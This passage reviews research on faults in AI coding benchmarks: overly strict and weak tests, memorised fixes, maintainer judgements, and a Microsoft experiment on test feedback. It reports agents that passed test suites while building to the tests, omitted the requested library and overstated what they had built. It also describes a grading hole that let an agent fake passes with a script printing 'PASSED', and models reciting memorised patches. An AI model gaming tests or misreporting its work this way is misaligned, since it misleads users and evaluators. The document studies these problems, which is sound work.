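Yu, Cao and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but some may be valid. The 53 repaired tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 501 of the rejections, almost a quarter, so some of their tests may still be too strict. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and assigned every one an error type, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). Wang and colleagues could not classify two-thirds of the patches in their own sample. The samples differ, but the SWE-ABS sample probably included some unclear cases too.

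The paper's main example is debatable. It is a Django issue about changing how the program passes a database password to another program, using a setting that must be text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents don't, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The original test used only text passwords. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords of any other type, so whether these patches are wrong depends on whether a number is a legitimate input.

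The paper also reports a false-rejection rate of 10.6% (53 of 500 tasks). As Wu and colleagues note, this is the share of tasks with problematic new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring the latter would require a set of patches already known to be correct.

### Correct patches that fail

A vague issue can also make correct patches fail, if the tests accept only one of several reasonable solutions. The 2024 filter was supposed to remove such tasks. But by early 2026 the best scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

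OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, which works out as 82:

- In 49, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the issue didn't specify.
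- In 26, the tests checked for additional features that the issue didn't mention.
- Seven had other problems.

The first group includes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a class-diagram program that comes with pylint take account of type hints, which programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, and the test file imports it by name. A patch that produces the right diagrams using a function with any other name fails, because the tests can't start without the import.

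The second group includes a SymPy task about `nthroot_mod`, which finds every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when a is divisible by p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. But the developer's pull request fixed three issues and also made the function work when p isn't prime. The task description contains only one of those issues, while the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed tests for the other two.

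Both tests are overly strict, but they need different repairs. The pylint test could check the diagram without importing the function. The SymPy task could either include the two missing issues in its description or drop the tests for them.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them, and a test that requires an unstated function name can make a model fail. If none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the share across all of Verified would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. The true share could be higher, because a model can pass a flawed task by happening to make the same choice as the developer. Even 16% is more than the 5% to 10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI, which argued that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low.

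Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave each issue and its tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task as having overly strict tests only if both models' answers were no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those without. In total, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%.

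In one of these tasks, a Django form for entering dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The issue's only requirement is that the form stop crashing. The test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0", so a patch that returns the date as submitted fails, although the form already returns other invalid dates as submitted.

The 30 leading submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. This gap could mean only that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the flagged tasks. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed.

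Some of those patches may be wrong, since loosening a test can also let incorrect patches through. Aggarwal and Hu checked for this using tasks that neither model had flagged. When they made Claude loosen those tests, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject valid work, but it doesn't establish how many.

### Models that remember the fix

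A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name if it learned the name during training. SWE-bench's issues and fixes and the projects' release notes are all public, so any of them may be in a model's training data.

OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new option called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the detail that Django introduced an option with that name in about version 4.1, and gives as the reason for implementing it that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A model that had never seen the option could have solved the issue equally well and still failed the tests.

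To look for memorised material more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

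All three models reproduced parts of some gold patches or task descriptions. According to one Django issue, a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Given part of that sentence and the task's number, GPT-5.2 produced the developer's exact condition, which also covers a missing password. Gemini was given only another task's number and produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the old code word for word.

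These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many. Some of this knowledge is legitimate, since a programmer who works with Django would be expected to know its release notes, and using them is different from reciting a patch. But both affect the score in the same way. When a test requires an arbitrary detail, two equally skilled models can score differently only because one learned that detail from its training data.

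Memorization also makes overly strict tests harder to find. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged four tasks that were labelled as fine in their comparison set, partly because nearly all the leading agents pass them. In each case, both judges identified a specific choice that the tests require but the issue leaves open, such as an exact error message. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that agents generally make the choices the tests require. For some of these tasks, though, the agents may have already seen the answer.

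Results on newer tasks roughly indicate how much familiarity matters. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. The best combination of agent and model resolved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench, but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The gap is consistent with agents having become tuned to the original projects, but the tasks may have differed in other ways.

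OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised fixes.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

In the original projects, a pull request had to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human reviewers' judgements.

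In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects outside SWE-bench. It passed the tests from the developers' own pull requests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, four of which had passed the tests, and concluded that none could be merged without further work.

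| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults in code quality | 50% | 64% |

The sample is tiny, but the tests seem to have measured whether the main function worked and little else. METR estimated that the four passing pull requests would each need another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on each issue. METR also warned that both projects have unusually high standards, and that a better agent or more specific instructions might have closed some of the gap.

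The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used Verified itself. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, but they knew that the patches had passed automated tests. METR told them to overlook any lack of new tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write them properly.

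Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original developers' patches, which the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

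The maintainers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting a patch that had passed:

- It didn't properly solve the problem in the issue.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

Patches rejected for the first reason are false passes. Those rejected for the second are close to it, since an issue rarely needs to state that everything else should keep working. Patches rejected for the third may meet every requirement in the issue, which usually doesn't cover style. METR's rejection rate therefore includes more than false passes, so it is unsurprisingly higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11%. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

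METR objects to reading a benchmark score of 60% as a sign that the model could resolve 60% of real issues. It explicitly does not claim that benchmark scores are useless for comparing models, or that the models can't write acceptable patches. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. METR also acknowledges that the study isn't a fair contest between models and people, because the agents had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments.

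The study also suggested that maintainers' acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a valid patch for only one of those issues. Aggarwal and Hu found that looser tests passed 61% of failed patches on the tasks they had flagged for suspect tests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because METR's sample was small and included failures of every kind. METR's maintainers could also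 reject a working patch for its style, so they might not have accepted a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected.

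## SWE-bench Pro: requirements rewritten by people, and still mismatched with the tests

OpenAI's 2024 filter discarded vague issues. For SWE-bench Pro (2025), Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, instead had people write out the details a model would need to pass the hidden tests. This prevented some false fails, but OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. The rewriting also did not strengthen the tests, and with a longer list of requirements, there are more that the tests may not check.

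### How people filled in the descriptions

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects for *SWE-Bench Pro*. They published 731 of these, from 11 open-source projects, and the later audits cover only those. The developers' solutions average 107 lines of code across four files, so the tasks are much larger than a typical bug fix in SWE-bench.

Deng and colleagues found tasks by comparing consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the gold patch. Some commits had almost no explanation. One was described only by the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The writers turned this into a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and a reference to the vCard standard for contact files.

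A finished prompt has up to three parts:

- The problem statement reads like a GitHub issue and draws on the original commit, pull request and discussion.
- The requirements list further details, such as the exact wording of an error message that a test looks for.
- The interface gives the names, file locations, inputs and outputs of any public functions or classes that the solution adds or changes. Tasks that need no such changes leave it out.

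The requirements and interface are there to stop overly strict tests from rejecting correct work. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, for example, an interface section would have specified the function name, `get_annotation`.

The tests stayed as the projects' developers had written them. Engineers ran them several times and removed the unreliable ones, and reviewers dropped any that were too broad or irrelevant to the description.

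GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added text and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails, in which correct solutions fail because the tests accept only a narrow range of solutions.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the added text can also help by revealing how the developer solved the problem. In an example Deng and colleagues give from the book catalogue Open Library, the requirements name the file to edit and the existing function to use for saving the data, although they say their requirements never include specific code or leak solutions. The experiment removed every kind of help at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each.

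### Requirements that no test enforces

The writers based the requirements on the gold patch as well as the tests, so a requirement could describe behavior that the developer had built but never tested. The prompt would then contain a constraint that no test enforces. Dropping a broad test could have the same effect if it was the only test that checked a stated requirement.

The Open Library task shows how easily this can happen. It asks for a program that looks up books on Google Books when Amazon has no record of them. Here are five of its requirements, in simplified form:

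| Requirement | What a test would have to do |
|---|---|
| Extract the title, authors, page count and other details | compare the output with the expected record |
| Skip the book if Google returns more than one match | supply two matches and check that the program saves nothing |
| Log a warning when that happens | read the log |
| Use Google only if the request sets two particular options | send requests with one of the options missing |
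| Call a new general function instead of the old Amazon-only code | record which function the program calls |

The problem statement lists some automated tests that the finished feature should pass. They cover the first two requirements in the table but not the other three. The hidden tests may cover more, but a program that met only the first two requirements would pass a suite limited to the listed tests.

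*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a confirmed case of missing tests in a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores copies of data so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. A patch can therefore pass with a cache that never holds anything, because its `setJSON` function, which should store a value, does nothing and its `getJSON` function, which should retrieve one, always returns false.

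### OpenAI's audit

In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the process:

1. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks (39%) as possibly broken.
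2. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which sometimes settles a detail that the prompt leaves open. A researcher reviewed their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the prompt, tests and gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

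OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four categories:

| Category | Fault | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | false fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | false fail |
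| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | false pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or suggests the wrong behaviour | false fail |

One misleading prompt concerns a function that converts table-of-contents entries to text. The prompt specifies the output down to the spacing and gives an example with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test requires two spaces, so a program that follows the example exactly will fail. With a vaguer prompt, the model might have looked for the right format in the existing code.

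The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to give a task several labels, so some of the disagreement may be about which fault was the main one. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet the engineers judged only 249 of the 286 tasks to be broken. Either OpenAI's statement refers only to the 200 tasks that the agents' review had found broken, or the final count also depended on how serious the faults were.

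### Why low coverage is easy to miss

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with 30 tasks (4.1%) in the agents' review. OpenAI takes the gap as a sign that the agents' review was conservative and undercounted tasks with several faults.

Another likely reason is that a weak test suite leaves less evidence. When an overly strict test rejects a sensible patch, the error message often shows which detail the test required, but an incomplete patch that passes a weak suite looks like any other success. To find the problem, someone has to check whether each requirement has a test, or run the suite on a patch that leaves something out.

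The automatic filter probably had the same difficulty. It used records of failed attempts, which help find tests that are too strict but not tests that accept everything. The engineers and agents reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit could not count any weak test suites among the other 445. If 5% of those had weak tests, that would add 22 tasks and raise the share of the benchmark with weak tests from 9.4% to about 12%. The 9.4% also leaves out any flagged tasks where low coverage was a secondary problem.

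These figures are hard to check from outside. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its overall finding without the labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't inspect the 69 tasks or work out what the filter missed.

A random sample avoids relying on the filter. Datacurve, which produces the competing benchmark DeepSWE, used one in a May 2026 audit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them three times each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

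| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The 8.5% is close to the engineers' 9.4% only by coincidence, because Datacurve measured errors on patches and OpenAI counted tasks. Datacurve's figures are also uncertain. With 30 tasks and up to 30 patches for each, a few bad tasks could account for most of the errors. The judge may have made mistakes too, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison.

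DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch, much as OpenAI recommended after its audit. This avoids inheriting tests from an old commit, but the prompts can still have gaps. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts (26%) as underspecified, meaning that they leave out a requirement that most of the models passing the task also skip. One prompt, for adding alerts to a monitoring tool, doesn't specify what a counter should show when a service recovers. DeepSWE's tests don't check the counter either, so they can still grade the task fairly. DeepSWE can therefore have many underspecified prompts and still be consistent with Datacurve's low rate of rejected correct patches.

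### Scale AI's repairs

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of the public benchmark. Dan and colleagues had checked all 731 tasks for faults in two ways. In one audit, a language-model agent compared each prompt with the tests and gold patch, looking for problems such as behaviour changes that no test exercised. In the other, a model examined failed attempts by four agent configurations and judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

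Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that a review by OpenAI's agents had found broken. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags. Of the 200 tasks, the team left 43 unchanged, repaired 68 and dropped 89. A final review of the whole set led to many smaller repairs, bringing the total number of repairs to 391. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

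| Fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the prompt doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Prompt gives away details of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because nearly half of it consists of repairs to grading files. Many of those repairs only stopped the software from running unrelated tests, but some grading faults were serious. The original software ran the tests in the same workspace the agent had used, so an agent could get full marks without editing the project by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version applies each patch to a clean copy of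 the project before testing it.

Weak tests were the main fault in 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark. That share is closer to the agents' figure in OpenAI's audit than to the engineers' figure, even though Dan and colleagues examined every task. But a task with both weak tests and an unstated requirement might appear only in the second row of their table.

If the tests enforced an unstated requirement, the engineers usually added it to the prompt. They almost always dropped tasks with weak tests, because the project's rules did not call for writing new tests. The only exception was a single assertion they added to one task.

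Adding a missing requirement could have a large effect. In a task for Vuls, a security scanner, a program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it uses the name of the application's folder. The original prompt led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". None of the earlier agent configurations had solved the task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it after the engineers stated that ".app" should be removed.

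Dan and colleagues also checked the edited prompts by having a second engineer write a solution from the new text, without seeing the original task or the gold patch. They kept an edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that a competent programmer can pass the tests from the description alone. But the check doesn't show that the tests enforce everything in the description, since a careful engineer's complete solution would pass weak tests too.

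The final checks had a similar limit. Dan and colleagues confirmed that every gold patch passed and that an empty patch failed every task. Neither check would detect a suite that accepts a half-finished patch, like the one for Flipt's cache. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so almost all of them can be passed, but any weak suites the audits missed would also help raise that score.

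### How much should a prompt reveal?

A longer prompt can prevent false fails, but it can also do some of the model's work. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes a rule for revealing only the names that a solution and its tests both depend on:

names to reveal = (defined in new code ∩ used in new tests) ∪ (defined in new tests ∩ used in new code)

Here ∩ means names in both groups, and ∪ combines the two results. The rule would reveal `get_annotation` in the pylint task, because the developer's code defines it and the tests import it. It would not reveal a helper function that only the developer's code uses, since another programmer could give that function any name or not write it at all.

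The researchers applied the rule to samples from five benchmarks and found at least one such name in 31% of the tasks from FEA-Bench, 35% from SWE-rebench, 50% from SWE-bench Pro, 65% from Doc2Feat-bench and 73% of the Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench. The samples contained only tasks in which two existing methods had found names to disclose, so the shares for the full benchmarks are probably lower. The kind of task doesn't fully explain how often tests depend on new names, because FEA-Bench and Doc2Feat-bench both consist of feature requests but have very different rates.

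On the Pro sample, the rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, while an automated imitation of Pro's approach revealed 17.2. The extra names made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the experiment. It solved 91 of the 131 tasks with only the rule's names and 92 to 95 with the longer lists. It attempted each task once per list, so a gap of one to four tasks could easily be chance.

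Describing a function can reveal much more than naming it. One Pro task is to write a function that chooses a suitable language setting for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. A short hint gives the function's name, location and arguments. A model-written hint in the style of Pro's full prompts is 13 times as long, and includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A test might legitimately require that error, but telling the model which command to run gives away part of the solution.

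The rule covers only names, so it would not have prevented the mismatches over "Sample.app" or the extra space, where the tests required a particular value.

People writing descriptions from scratch also tend to reveal too much. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) gives agents a series of development milestones, each with a written specification. Its annotators revised the specifications for 71% of the milestones. Of these revisions, 39% removed implementation details, 31% removed test details, 25% tightened vague or inaccurate requirements, and only 5% added missing ones. The annotators then had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone from its specification alone. When it failed, they added only the conventions it could not have inferred.

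### Model judges and looser tests

Reviews by engineers are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu used their two model judges on Pro as well. The judges flagged 258 of its 731 public tasks (35%) as having overly strict tests, compared with 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The main round of judging cost $94 for both benchmarks together.

Each judge gives a task a score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable correct fix would pass. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as one exact wording of a message. A 4 means the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. A task is flagged only if both judges give it at least a 3.

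The 35% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for all four kinds of fault combined. One reason may be that 143 of the 258 tasks scored only 3, and OpenAI's reviewers may not have considered every such task broken. The judges also saw only the prompt and tests, whereas OpenAI's agents could look in the project for conventions that settled details the prompt left open.

The method was less reliable on Pro than on the original SWE-bench. On held-out validation tasks, the judges flagged 65 of 67 SWE-bench tasks whose tests OpenAI's annotators had unanimously rated too strict, but only 35 of 45 Pro tasks with the same fault, which came from a separate repair project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Aggarwal and Hu note that Pro's prompts state more names and messages, so more of what the tests check appears to be specified. They had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so their 4% false-alarm rate comes from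 SWE-bench Verified and may differ for Pro.

They estimated the effect on scores only for Verified, by regrading failed patches from the 30 leading submissions with looser tests. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two judges, loosened the tests, typically by changing about 11 lines of code. The new tests still had to fail on the unfixed project and accept both the gold patch and the patches that had passed before. Claude produced valid changes for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined to change the other 15.

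In one task, the issue is a request for pylint to follow a standard that puts a program's data in `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires a folder for temporary cached files, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. Claude's looser version is fairer to correct patches, and all 30 passed it. But it is also a weaker test, because it would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location that the issue gives no reason to use.

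If every patch that passed the looser tests (61% of the 2,186 failed ones) were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. The rankings would also change for 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places. Here are five of them:

| Submission | Tasks solved (rank) | With looser tests (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 (joint 1st) | 437 (3rd) |
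| Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 394 (3rd) | 439 (1st) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 (joint 6th) | 438 (2nd) |
| JoyCode | 373 (joint 14th) | 406 (24th) |
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 (joint 23rd) | 419 (joint 14th) |

Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits because some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 120 failed patches passed, 96 of them from just five tasks. They inspected a few patches from each of these five tasks and found that, in four of the tasks, the patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related one that the original test had covered. Loosening the unflagged tests added only two to six tasks to each submission's score, far fewer than loosening the flagged tests did.

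The experiment also relied on Claude to judge and rewrite the tests. As a check, Aggarwal and Hu withheld the judges' comments and let Claude decide whether a test needed changing. It left all 79 unflagged tasks alone and produced valid changes for 82 of the 108 flagged ones. After those changes, 49% of the failed patches passed. Claude could separate the two groups without the comments, but it may have been repeating its own earlier judgement.

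## An experiment in which agents passed 222 tests without delivering the requested library

Agents working on SWE-bench or SWE-bench Pro never see the results of the hidden tests, but in everyday use an agent can often run a test suite as it works, read the failures and try again. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined how this affects whether agents meet a requirement that the tests don't check. They asked two agents for a library of reusable components. Several of the resulting programs passed all or nearly all of the 222 tests, although parts of the library were missing or unused.

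### What the tests could observe

The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, a set of interface components used in Microsoft's Office and Teams. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages. The new version had to work in Angular, a different framework, and other programmers had to be able to import its parts and combine them. The task description asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". Where the description was unclear, the React code was the standard for correctness.

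The tests operate the table in a real browser. For example, one test clicks a column heading and checks that the rows change order. A library displays nothing by itself, so to run the tests, an agent had to write a demonstration page that puts the table on the screen.

This made it possible to pass without the library. Here is a simplified version of the column-resizing code that one agent delivered:

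```typescript
// In the library. The page never calls this.
class ColumnSizing {
  resize(column, change) { /* works out the new width */ }
}

// In the demonstration page. The tests observe this.
resize(column, change) {
  this.width[column] = Math.max(80, this.width[column] + change);
}
```

A column behaves the same way in the browser whichever copy runs, so by the earlier proof about structural constraints, more tests of the page would not distinguish the two copies. But a programmer who imports this library gets the untested copy.

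### Three conditions and eighteen runs

Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times in each of three conditions:

- No access: The prompt told the agent to build and test its components and to stop when it believed they were complete. The researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
- Access with a caution: The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
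- Access with a looser prompt: The caution was gone. The prompt told the agent to read the names of failing tests, fix the components and run the tests again. It could finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The task description, with its demand for reusable parts, was identical in all 18 runs.

### Auditing the library

Ma and colleagues audited four parts of the table that have to keep track of something: which rows the user has selected, how the rows are sorted, how wide the columns are, and which cell is active as the user moves around with the keyboard. For each part, they found the relevant code in the library and in the demonstration page, then counted the places where the page called the library. There were three possible verdicts:

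- Used: the page calls the library's code.
- Unused: the library has code for the job, but the page has its own copy and never calls the library's.
- Missing: the library has no code for the job, or only draws the controls. The behaviour exists only in the page.

To check the verdicts, the researchers disabled library methods and reran the relevant tests, a technique called ablation. Two runs with the looser prompt make the clearest comparison, because both had passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing. Disabling the library's resize method broke 12 of the 29 tests for Claude's program and none for GPT's, because GPT's page was doing the resizing itself.

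Disabling the library code did not change the test results for any of the 12 parts that the researchers had judged unused. When they disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries that they had judged to be in use, the number of passing tests fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other. Including Claude's resize method, they checked three of the 24 "used" verdicts for pages that agents had written. Some of the other 21 could be wrong, because the audit counts any matching name in the page as a use of the library. It is therefore more likely to miss an unused library than to report a used one as unused.

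### Results

| Agent | Condition | Tests passed, by run | Parts unused or missing, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Access with a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Access with a looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | No access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | Access with a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Access with a looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

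Eleven of the 12 agents with access to the tests ran them, and all 11 passed 221 or 222. In seven of those runs, at least one of the four parts was unused or missing. In the most extreme run, a GPT agent wrote a single 1,758-line file with no library and passed 221 tests. Yet its final message listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing as implemented.

The six agents without access delivered real libraries, but each failed between 33 and 74 of the researchers' tests. These agents had mostly relied on their own unit tests, which call pieces of code directly instead of operating the table in a browser. One Claude agent considered a browser test but decided against it because the unit tests "cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the researchers' tests, the fewest of the six.

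The agents with access also left out other things that the 222 tests don't check. All three Claude agents without access included the file needed to publish an Angular library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six Claude agents with access included either. GPT wrote no unit tests in its six runs with access.

The GPT run that scored 161 is the exception among the runs with access to the tests. The agent opened the testing tool's help text once but never ran the suite, and after about nine minutes it delivered a library without a demonstration page. The researchers connected the library to their own page, and it scored within the range of the runs without access. Ma and colleagues conclude that running the tests, not just having access to them, leads agents to build for them. That is plausible, but it rests on one unusually short run in which the agent wrote no page that could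 have bypassed the library.

Keyboard navigation was mostly an exception. In 10 of the 11 runs where the agent wrote a page, the page used the library's navigation code. The task description asked for navigation as Angular directives, which a page can switch on by adding an attribute to an element, and for sorting and selection as services, which the page has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may matter, but they didn't test it.

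### The score did not reveal the missing library

The experiment supports two claims that need different evidence: the score did not reveal a violation of the task, and feedback from the tests changed what the agents built.

The experiment clearly shows that a high test score doesn't guarantee a library. A program with no library passed 221 tests, while programs that used their libraries throughout passed 222. One clear example is enough to show this, so the small sample hardly matters. But the experiment used only one task, which limits how far the result generalises, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is.

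Missing library code violates the prompt more clearly than unused library code does, because the task asked for a reusable library and an unused one might still work for somebody else. The researchers scored these runs only on the agents' own pages, so nobody knows how many tests the unused libraries would have passed.

The tests could also have enforced much more of the requirement. A component library has to be tested through a page that uses it, as Ma and colleagues argue, but the agent doesn't have to write that page. For the runs without access, the researchers wrote the pages themselves and connected them to the agents' libraries. If they had done this for every run, a program without a library would have failed.

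That takes more work, because the task description let agents name their own sorting and selection services, and some of the researchers' pages needed over 300 lines of code to adapt to the agent's choices. If the prompt specified the names, as SWE-bench Pro's interface sections do, one page would work for every submission.

### Did feedback from the tests change what the agents built?

Feedback almost certainly improved the table's behaviour. Agents without access to the tests scored about 170 on average, while every agent that ran them scored at least 221. The effect on the untested requirement is harder to establish because the audit differed between conditions.

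The runs without access could not receive an "unused" verdict because the researchers had written those pages specifically to call the library. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that the agents would have used their own libraries. One Claude agent without access reported building a demo app with sorting and selection, although Ma and colleagues say none of the six runs shipped a demo. An audit of that app might have given a fairer comparison.

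The "missing" verdict is easier to compare because it depends mostly on what is in the library. Three of the 12 runs with access had a missing part. The results list none among the six without access, but according to an appendix, one of those Claude libraries had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys. The researchers' page supplied that behaviour, and they marked the part as used. It looks missing by their own definition, which would make the count three of 12 runs with access and one of six without.

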